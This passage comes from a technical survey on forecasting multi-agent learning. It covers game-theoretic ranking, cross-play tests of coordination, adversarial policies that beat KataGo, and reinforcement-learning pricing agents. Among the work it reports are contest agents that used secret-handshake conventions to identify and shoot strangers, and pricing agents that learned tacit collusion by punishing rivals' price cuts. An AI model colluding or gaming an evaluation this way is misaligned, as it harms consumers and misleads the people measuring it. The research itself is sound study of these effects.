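| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Newcomer | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Against players who follow the old equilibrium, the new strategy wins two thirds of its games and loses the rest, averaging 1/3 point per game, so players have a reason to adopt it. They also no longer have a reason to play paper, because the new strategy does as well as paper against rock and scissors, and better than paper against both paper and the new strategy.

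The three remaining strategies form a new cycle. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats the newcomer, and the newcomer beats rock. In the new equilibrium each has a probability of one third, and paper would lose an average of 1/3 point per game. The forecast that paper would persist was wrong, even though the original table still gives the correct payoff for every match between the original three strategies.

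Adding strategies one at a time doesn't necessarily improve the forecast either. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies, in which strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 points whatever the opponent does, so each new strategy replaces the previous one in the forecast. Strategy 4 earns 4 points against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2 and 8 against strategy 3. If the forecaster adds the strategies in order, the amount a player could gain by switching to strategy 4 rises from 3 to 4 and then to 5. It falls to zero only when the forecaster adds strategy 4.

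Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects the solution of a restricted table to that of the full game. Confidence in a forecast therefore depends mostly on experiments.

### Ranking strategies by evolutionary flow

A table can have several equilibria, and learning may not reach any of them. *α-rank*, a method proposed by Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, instead estimates how often strategies would replace one another. Imagine a population of $m$ players who all use the same strategy. Occasionally one of them tries a different strategy at random, and players tend to copy whoever earns more. The probability that the new strategy takes over the whole population is

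$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the new strategy's payoff advantage, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. If $\Delta$ is zero, the probability is $1/m$. In rock-paper-scissors with 50 players and $\alpha = 0.1$, a winning strategy has an advantage of 2 and takes over about 18% of the time, while a losing strategy takes over about once in 100,000 attempts.

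The analyst uses these probabilities to calculate each strategy's score, which is the share of time that the population spends at that strategy in the long run. They then repeat the calculation with larger values of $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. Strategies that die out get a score close to zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, α-rank gives each strategy a third. When the newcomer is added as a fourth strategy, scissors gets 40%, the newcomer 30%, rock 20% and paper 10%. Paper survives because a population of rock players is as likely to switch to paper as to the newcomer. Under the replicator equation, where all four strategies can be present at once, paper would die out because the newcomer always grows faster, and the other three would generally keep cycling. The forecast therefore depends on how strategies spread as well as on the payoffs. α-rank assumes that new strategies are so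 rare that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives, which may not be true of a population that is learning quickly.

Wellman and colleagues describe an application to 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different points in training. The version saved after 99.4% of training came first, with a score of 39%. But the version saved after 86.4% came fifth, ahead of several that had trained for longer, so training time alone would not have predicted the order.

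For two or more populations, α-rank ranks combinations of strategies. With strong selection, it concentrates on *sink equilibria*, which are groups of combinations that players never leave if they switch only to strategies with at least as high a payoff. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) describes these groups as an approximation of the attractors of the replicator equation. They are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, since the computing time grows only as a power of the number of combinations.

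When $\alpha$ is very large, only the order of the payoffs matters, as *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) points out. This saves simulations when one strategy is clearly better, but not when two are nearly equal. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) proves an upper bound on the number of games that grows roughly as one over the square of the smallest payoff difference. Payoffs 0.01 apart could therefore take about a hundred times as many games to distinguish as payoffs 0.1 apart.

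### Where the cycles are in real games

A new agent can easily make a forecast wrong in a game with many cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied where cycles occur in nine games that people play, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they used about 1,000 search programs per game, which looked ahead by different amounts and made different random choices. Some of the programs tried to lose.

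They then found the equilibrium of the payoff table, set aside the strategies in it as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the strategies that remained each time. In the example with the newcomer, the first cluster contains rock, scissors and the newcomer, and the second contains only paper. The first cluster as a whole beats paper, although rock alone loses to it. A large cluster means that many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles.

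In all nine games, the clusters were small among the weakest strategies, largest at intermediate skill, and small again among the strongest. Czarnecki and colleagues compare this shape to a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in human games from two online chess sites, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

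Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that some cycles are extremely long, with 47 strategies in tic-tac-toe and at least $2^{1000}$ in Go. In these cycles, two players use their opening moves as a code to identify themselves, then deliberately win or lose according to a prearranged table. No sensible player would use most of these strategies, but a learning algorithm might try strategies that a person would not.

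These results suggest that forecasts based on agents of middling skill should change often, because many other styles can still beat the current ones. Forecasts should become more stable as the agents approach the best possible play. In a related test, Czarnecki and colleagues repeatedly replaced the oldest strategy in a population with the weakest available one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost all of the real games. In the chess records, 50 strategies were enough. There is no simple way to know the critical size for a new game without exploring the whole game.

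The evidence is strongest for two-player zero-sum games. It also depends on which strategies the researchers sampled. Search programs from one family may play more alike as they get stronger, so the sample could miss some cycles among the strongest strategies. The pattern fails in Blotto, where players divide their forces between several battlefields, because the clusters keep growing as skill increases. People tend to keep playing games that reward practice, but researchers often design MARL environments for other reasons, so those environments may not show the same pattern.

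Even a long period of stability doesn't prove that a forecast is final. In hide-and-seek, ramp defence looked like the last strategy for about 270 million games, until box surfing appeared.

### Searching for the missing strategies

Forecasters can search for missing strategies with *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Each round starts by solving the current payoff table to get a mixture of known policies for each player. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the other players' mixtures. These mixtures stay fixed during training, so the new agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. After training, the new policy is added to the table, and further simulations fill in its payoffs.

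This works well in the example with the newcomer. Rock, paper and scissors each earn zero on average against an equal mixture of the three, but the newcomer earns 1/3 point. An exact search would find the newcomer, and the next table would give the correct forecast. Another search would then find nothing that earns more than zero, so the procedure could stop.

The search can sometimes reach the correct equilibrium without finding every strategy. Starting from rock alone, it could add the newcomer and then scissors, and never find paper. In the worst case, though, it has to add every strategy. Lanctot and colleagues give the example of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses all three actions.

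There is evidence that such searches find useful strategies. Wellman and colleagues report that in several simulated trading games, reinforcement learning produced strategies that did better than earlier ones written by people. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained agents to beat a fixed opponent. These agents learned to exploit both weak and strong opponents, including one trained with AlphaZero.

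A search that finds a better strategy proves the forecast wrong, but the search is itself a learning run and may miss one that exists. If the newcomer were as hard to discover as box surfing, a search that ended after 100 million games might find nothing better than rock, paper and scissors. The forecaster would see the same result as if no better strategy existed, and would keep the wrong forecast. In a large game, an unsuccessful search usually can't prove the forecast right because, as Timbers and colleagues note, finding the exact best response requires going through the whole game tree, which is infeasible.

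PSRO can also stop improving before it reaches an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues tested it on Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough to calculate exactly how much each player could gain by switching strategy. This amount fell quickly, then levelled off. A competing method, neural fictitious self-play, improved more slowly but ended closer to equilibrium. PSRO did better against fixed opponents, probably because it had trained its policies to exploit weaknesses. Lanctot and colleagues think PSRO ended further from equilibrium because it mixes whole policies, while neural fictitious self-play can learn a different mixture of actions for each situation.

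Another difficulty is choosing which opponents to train against. A policy trained only against the equilibrium mixture of the current table may do badly against other strategies. In one simple auction, even adding random strategies made the search considerably faster. PSRO therefore allows other mixtures, including ones that give every known policy at least a small probability. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, found that comparisons between these options are sensitive to how one measures success.

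Recent studies have tried to improve different parts of the procedure. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes strategies as readable code. This might help find tricks that people already know but that trial and error rarely discovers. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses to compare ways of choosing the mixture, so luck in training doesn't affect the results. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't test the training of best responses, which is the step most likely to fail in a large game.

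One could measure how often that step fails by removing a strong strategy from the table, running the search with many seeds, and counting the runs that find that strategy or an equally good one. The success rate would probably be too optimistic for strategies that nobody has found yet, since those are likely to be harder to discover.

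## Tests with unfamiliar partners and opponents

Agents that cooperate well in training may depend on habits that only their training partners share. Their training scores don't reveal this, because they always play with those partners. Researchers therefore test trained agents with partners and opponents they have never met. Depending on the game, the agents lose anywhere from almost none to most of their score.

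### Private conventions and cross-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers without communicating. They get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Two agents that train together soon settle on one lever and score 1 point every time. A second pair will do equally well, but probably with a different lever. If an agent from one pair then plays with an agent from the other, their expected score drops from 1 to 0.1, because there is only a one in ten chance that both pairs settled on the same lever.

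A *convention* of this kind is an arbitrary choice that works only because the partner makes the same one. To find out how much agents rely on conventions, researchers use *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Suppose there are $S$ runs that differ only in the seed, and let $J_{ij}$ be the average score when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The average scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners are

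$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J_{ii}, \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}$$

A large gap between the two means that the agents depend on their own partners. An ordinary training curve shows only $\overline{SP}$.

Lanctot and colleagues made this comparison in 2017, in the same study that introduced PSRO. In their game of laser tag, two agents move around a small maze, see only part of it, and earn a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. In two other games, the agents collect apples or walk to separate destinations. The table gives the total reward of both players, averaged over 100 episodes per pair:

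| Game | Trained together | From different runs | Loss | Loss after training against mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Collecting apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Walking to destinations | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2.2% | none |

The agents from different runs had trained identically except for the seed. The loss was greater on larger maps, where each agent could see a smaller share of what was going on. There was almost no loss in the last two games, presumably because an agent can do well there whatever the other does. Simulated pricing agents can overfit to their rivals in a similar way.

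The last column shows results for agents trained with a version of PSRO against mixtures of earlier policies. On the largest map, this raised the score with an unfamiliar partner from 5.7 to 15.9. Most of the benefit came from the first few layers of policies, since the loss was 24.6% with three layers, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. In the walking game, however, where unfamiliar partners had caused few problems, agents trained against mixtures scored 14% less with them than ordinary agents did.

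### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards of five colours in the right order, and can give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. A hint can also carry a hidden meaning if both players know the code, so players have many opportunities to form private conventions.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, one for every combination of four network designs and three random seeds. The four methods were the leading Hanabi method at the time, that method with either of two additions, and that method with both. One addition made the agents also predict whether each of their cards was playable. The other was *Other-Play*, the researchers' own method.

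| Method | Familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with familiar partners are too close together to predict the scores with unfamiliar partners. In one pair trained with the basic method, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

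Other-Play prevents many such misunderstandings by changing the training objective. Some relabellings leave the rules of a game unchanged, such as swapping two colours in Hanabi. If $\Phi$ is the set of all these relabellings, the agents learn to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

which is the average score when a random relabelling $\phi$ applies to the partner's policy. In practice, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player in every game. A code such as "blue means discard" then can't develop, because the card that is blue for one player may be red for the other.

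In one version of the lever game, two players score only if they pick the same one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. Ordinary training avoids the 0.9 lever because a pair can earn more with any of the others. Under Other-Play, an agent that picks a 1-point lever is matched with a partner that picks one of those nine at random, so it earns 0.11 points on average. Both players can settle on the 0.9 lever without prior agreement because it is the only one with that payoff. In 30 training runs, Other-Play agents chose it and still earned 0.9 points with unfamiliar partners, while agents from ordinary training failed to coordinate.

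Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent from ordinary self-play. Players averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. These results support Other-Play, but they also show that cross-play scores can poorly predict how an agent will do with people. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the seed, which would have suggested a much higher score with people.

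Cross-play between seeds has since become the standard test of *zero-shot coordination*, cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together. In real use, however, different companies would write their own programs, which would differ in more than the seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such differences matter for Other-Play in Yokai, a newer cooperative game. They trained eight seeds for each of 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. They dropped half of the versions because these played too poorly even with familiar partners. Among the other eleven, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one.

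This result supports using the less demanding test, but one team wrote all the versions, and independent teams might also interpret the method itself differently. The study covers one game and one method, and Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for others.

### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give a reason to expect self-play to work better in competition than in cooperation. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent will do at least as well as it expected if the real opponent makes a mistake. In one of their examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, so an agent that counts on a perfect partner may choose a plan expecting 8 points and get 1.

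They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems, such as narrow passages where the cooks get in each other's way or a counter that one cook has to pass ingredients across.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a model that imitates human play, and the other half to train a second model as a stand-in for a new human partner. Some agents learned by self-play or in a population of agents, and others learned by playing with the first human model. The agents trained without a human model did very well with partners like themselves but far worse with the stand-in, often no better than the simple imitation model. Those trained with the first human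 model did much better with the stand-in. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

A wrong model of the partner can also be worse than none. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that worked well with an exact model of its partner. With the model from the other half of the recordings, it could do much worse than a planner that assumed a perfect partner, because the two cooks got stuck.

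Later work in Overcooked has concentrated on giving agents more varied partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a remaining failure in a kitchen where a person decided to cook only tomato soup. The agent, which had trained with a pool of other agents using a method called fictitious co-play, ignored this and added onions, making the soup worthless. A pool of agents that all try to score as many points as possible is unlikely to include one that avoids onions regardless of the score.

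*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen, this was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner, though the margin was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). The participants followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned only the most common one would have had trouble with some people. *CooT* (2025) also used Overcooked, and each participant played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

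### Melting Pot

Hanabi and Overcooked are purely cooperative. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, also includes competitive games and games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) call each environment a *substrate*. Developers can train agents in a substrate for as long as they like. The test uses the same substrate, but some of the players come from a *background population* of agents that the trained agents have never met. Each combination of a substrate and a background population is a *scenario*.

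The trained agents far outnumber the strangers in some scenarios and are far outnumbered in others. The score is the average reward of the trained agents only. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

High training scores often came with low test scores. In a stag hunt with eight players, Leibo and colleagues compared agents that learned from their own rewards with agents that learned from the group's average reward. With two of the learning methods, both types scored similarly in training, but the agents trained on the group's average did little better than random ones in the tests. They had trained only with cooperators, so they had not learned to protect themselves from partners that didn't cooperate.

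In Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking apples, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random agents in this game, so training on group rewards does not always transfer badly. A forecaster would need to know which kind of game the agents will face as well as how they trained.

A low test score can also mean that the agents never learned the behaviour in training, as happened with cooking in the first version's cooking games. High scores can mislead too, because Leibo and colleagues and Agapiou and colleagues both put scores on a scale from the worst agent to the best. In Coins, a two-player game about cooperation, random agents did so badly that all the trained agents appeared to do well. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the trained agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

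The ranking of learning methods also changed between the versions. The method that came last of three in the first version came first in the second, probably because the researchers had added a component that keeps rewards on a common scale.

### A contest with a secret handshake

In 2023, more than 100 teams entered a contest based on four Melting Pot environments. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final, which used 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Eight finalists beat the best earlier method. Some of them used reinforcement learning, but the winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand.

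The winning rules relied on private conventions. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the agents in Clean Up first walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two closest to the river became cleaners and the others picked apples. In a game about claiming territory, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. The agents treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger and tried to shoot it. This helped them win the contest, although Czarnecki and colleagues had described players that identify each other by their opening moves as a mathematical curiosity.

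Conventions helped because the contest often placed several of a team's agents in the same game and counted only those agents' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that strangers in these games often did badly alongside the top teams' agents. In one recording, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. The contest was meant to reward cooperation with strangers, but a team could win by recognising and excluding them. The organisers also suspect that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the practice ones.

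In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later analysed the entries using labels for what each scenario demanded, such as following a convention or returning a favour. The leading entries had an advantage mainly where none of these demands applied. Some lower-scoring teams seemed better at following conventions and reciprocating.

The contest data can also be used to test forecasts of how agents will do with strangers. The appendix compares three ways of forecasting eight entries' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that an entry would get its average score gave a mean squared error of 0.042. A model of each entry's strengths, based on the environment and four labels, reduced this to 0.025. A general-purpose machine learning model that used data from all eight entries reached 0.012. These are real improvements, but every forecast was for one of the same four environments,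 and the best model's data included other entries' results in the same scenario.

Tešić and colleagues used an even easier test for their forecasts. They divided each entry's results into blocks of five episodes and put 80% of the blocks in the training set, so most of the blocks they predicted came from scenarios that were also in the training data. Even so, the forecasts for several entries were poor.

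### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

The argument of Carroll and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar opponents who make mistakes pose little threat to a competitive agent that plays almost perfectly. It doesn't cover opponents that look for the agent's own mistakes.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. KataGo had learned mainly from tens of millions of games against itself. The researchers kept a copy of KataGo fixed and rewarded the opponent only for beating that copy. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo had enough search time to play at a superhuman level.

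The new program was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by steering the game towards an unusual kind of position in which KataGo misjudged the safety of a large group of its own stones. People learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without help from a computer. Nobody could have predicted this cycle from Elo ratings, since amateurs beat the new program, the new program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

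Self-play on a vast scale had not exposed the weakness because both players in each game were copies of KataGo and misjudged the same positions. Either copy was unlikely to steer play towards those positions, so they seldom came up, and when they did, the opponent was unlikely to exploit them. More games of the same kind mostly improved play in positions that the program already reached. Searching further ahead during a game helped less than one might expect, because the search uses the same network to judge where each line of play leads.

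Later defences had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three. The first added positions of the dangerous kind to KataGo's training, the second alternated repeatedly between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and the third replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of these versions resisted known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against them respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, so a forecaster could have predicted the general type of weakness but not its exact form.

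### Self-play that transferred to traffic

Self-play can also produce behaviour that works well outside training. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely in simulation, without any recordings of human drivers. The simulated vehicles covered 1.6 billion kilometres. One neural network controlled all of them, but each had a random size and random preferences, such as how strongly to avoid delays or discomfort. Each vehicle therefore shared the road with both cautious and aggressive drivers.

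The researchers then tested the policy on three benchmarks that other groups had built, including some based on recordings of real traffic. It outperformed the best earlier methods on all three, even though many of those methods had learned from human driving. In the researchers' own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

Traffic is in some ways a favourable case because lanes, traffic lights and the need to avoid collisions limit what a sensible driver can do. Agents and people are therefore likely to behave alike without having practised together. In recorded scenes, the other vehicles may also just repeat their original movements. Such tests show that a policy can drive safely among people who behave normally, but they show less about situations where two drivers must work out who goes first.

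### Cooperation from a mixed pool

Unfamiliar partners can be useful in training as well as in testing, and can change which behaviour emerges. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, using a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Independent learners usually end up defecting in this game, even though both would earn more if both cooperated.

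Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent. In the other half, its partner followed a fixed rule made up of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The program drew these numbers at random for every game. Nobody told the agents what kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves.

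Learning agents trained with the mixed pool of partners came to cooperate with each other. This happened with both a standard learning method and a new one that predicts how the game will continue, with results for each averaged over ten seeds. The agents ended up defecting when they trained only with another learner, or when they trained with the mixed pool but were told at the start who their partner was.

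Based on earlier work, Weis and colleagues expected cooperation to emerge in three steps, and they tested each one separately. First, they trained an agent only against the fixed rules. It learned to recognise its partner's rule during a game and adjust its play. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, steering its partner into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the reward. Finally, they let two extorting agents learn against each other, and the agents pushed each other into cooperating more.

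The comparisons support this explanation, because removing either the variety of partners or the need to identify them removed the cooperation. But the game is small, with two actions, and the main result is about learners that trained in the same run, so cross-play between runs would be a useful next test.

The experiment shows that a forecast can depend on the choice of training partners. A developer who trained only pairs of learners could have concluded that this kind of agent defects. Adding partners that choose their rules at random and never learn reversed the result.

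### Why some behaviour transfers

Training with many partners is not enough if they are all similar. Before settling on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tried training a population of Hanabi agents together, and also training agents in levels, where each level learns to play with the one below. Neither method produced high scores in cross-play. Training in a population didn't prepare Overcooked agents to play with people either. In the successful cases, the partners differed in the way that later mattered, such as the meaning of a colour, the style of driving or the willingness to cooperate.

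How well unfamiliar agents do together also depends on the game. If there are $n$ equally good conventions and each training run settles on one at random, agents from two different runs agree with probability $1/n$. If they have to agree on three separate choices with ten options each, the probability is one in a thousand. This may be why the basic Hanabi agents did so badly together, while changing partners hardly affected agents that collected apples. A forecaster can sometimes estimate the number of equally good conventions from the rules, before any training.

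The test conditions should also resemble the conditions of use. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Suárez, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which tasks, maps and opponents were new to the agents. The best entry scored four times as much as the organisers' baseline. Success in this contest is better evidence that an agent will work in a changing environment than success in Melting Pot, which changes only the other players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor to the Melting Pot contest, run by some of the same organisers for agents based on language models. The organisers withheld information about the test situations so that entrants could not tailor their agents to them.

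Even a varied and realistic test measures only what usually happens. Suppose an agent has a weakness that ordinary opponents trigger in one game out of a million. A test of 10,000 games then has a 99% chance of missing it, but an opponent that has learned to trigger it can win almost every time. The driving benchmarks and Overcooked experiments test agents with ordinary partners, so they support forecasts about ordinary use. A forecast that also covers hostile opponents requires a search for the worst case, repeated whenever the agent changes. The defended versions of KataGo could look safe against the old attacks and still lose most of their games to new ones.

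## Pricing algorithms: simulations checked against real markets

Pricing software is one of the few cases where researchers can check simulations of learning agents against real-world measurements. In simulations, sellers that set prices by reinforcement learning often end up charging far more than they would under normal competition. Economists found that profit margins on petrol in Germany also rose after many stations seem to have adopted pricing software. The simulations were therefore right about the direction of the change, but they were a much poorer guide to its size, speed and cause.

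### Two sellers that learn to charge high prices

The best-known simulation comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. In every round, both choose one of 15 prices at the same time. The share of customers who buy from seller $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

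where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices. The remaining customers buy nothing, and the seller's profit is $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$.

If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium would be for both to charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. But if two separate sellers both charged that price, either could gain by undercutting the other. If one cut its price to 1.66, it would earn 0.41 in that round, and the other would earn only 0.20.

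Each seller uses Q-learning. The state is the pair of prices from the previous round, which gives 225 states and 3,375 Q-values. If undercutting leads the other seller to charge less in the next round, the estimated value of undercutting goes down. A seller can therefore learn that a price cut is unprofitable, even though it isn't programmed with any concept of a competitor.

To learn this, the sellers have to experiment. They choose every price at random at first, and the probability of a random choice after $t$ rounds is $e^{-\beta t}$. In the main experiment, this probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million.

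Calvano and colleagues measured the result with what later studies call the *collusion index*:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

Suppose the sellers earn 0.31 each, the competitive profit is 0.22 and the monopoly profit is 0.34. The index is then $0.09/0.12 = 0.75$, so the sellers have captured three quarters of the possible gain from not competing. But a moderate score doesn't require learning. Two sellers that always picked prices at random would score about 0.5 in this market, because most of the 15 prices are above the competitive one.

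The learners did much better than that. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 runs for each, and the average index was always between about 0.7 and 0.9. In the main experiment it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The pricing patterns varied much more from run to run. Although the two sellers were identical, they settled on the same constant price in only 28% of the runs. In the rest, they charged different prices, moved through a repeating cycle of prices, or both.

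Economists usually reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding each other for keeping to them and punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues looked for punishment by forcing one seller to undercut for a single round. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. Both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced price cut lost money overall.

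Sellers charged close to the competitive price if they had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profits. Theory predicts this if punishment sustains high prices, because a seller without memory can't punish and a short-sighted one isn't deterred. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to collude. This would be a problem for regulators, because competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and the sellers never communicated.

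### The effect of a new rival

A firm would probably train its software before using it in a real market, where the other sellers would have trained separately. Calvano and colleagues imitated this by pairing sellers from different training runs, as cross-play does in cooperative games. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. As the sellers continued to learn, it regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

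Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran a stricter test by switching learning off. They used 20 prices and eight levels of production cost. Sellers that had trained together had average indices between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the cost. When they met rivals from other runs with the same costs, their profits fell to roughly competitive levels, and playing for longer didn't raise them.

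The researchers also matched sellers with rivals whose costs differed from those of their training partners. They had designed the market so that competitive and monopoly profits were the same at every cost level, so changing the costs didn't change how much sellers could gain. The index still fell by 72% on average. It fell most when the costs were nearly the same, and when it stayed higher, most of the gain went to the seller with lower costs.

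Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs in the market of Calvano and colleagues, then made 2,000 new pairings with learning off. Their index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, but it is based on prices, so it isn't directly comparable with Calvano and colleagues' profit-based index. If both sellers charge the same price, those values correspond to about 0.87 and 0.21 on the profit scale, which is almost the same drop that Calvano and colleagues found immediately after they changed the rivals.

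| Study | Trained together | New rival | Index based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.85 | about 0.2 at first | Profits |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.87 | about 0 | Profits |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 0.67 | 0.13 | Prices |

Two pairs of sellers can charge the same high price and still react differently to every other combination of prices. When a seller from one pair meets a seller from the other, they soon reach prices to which each responds differently from the other's old partner. High prices therefore depend mostly on the particular pairing. In the registered experiment of Arslan and colleagues, sellers earned more when they kept the same rival, which fits this explanation.

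Eschenbaum and colleagues found one exception, in markets where each seller could see only its own last price. There, the index with a new rival was almost the same as in training, because a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't become dependent on how that rival sets them. High prices appeared in only some of these training markets, mainly those with higher costs. These prices were hardly collusion by the economists' definition, because a seller with a fixed strategy can't punish a price cut that it doesn't see.

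Real sellers would also differ in how they learn. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) gave simulated sellers different learning settings and found that it became difficult for all of them to earn more than the competitive profit. High profits returned when the sellers had a second objective and modelled their rivals' behaviour. A forecast based on two copies of one algorithm can therefore be wrong even if the simulated market is accurate.

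### Strategy or poor exploration?

Researchers disagree about why the prices are high. Calvano and colleagues attribute them to punishment, while critics suspect that the sellers fail to learn how they could earn more. As exploration fades, a pair of sellers tries only a few combinations of prices, and their estimates for the others go out of date. A seller may have tried a certain price cut only when its rival was still choosing prices at random. If the cut has since become profitable, the seller won't learn this unless it tries the cut again.

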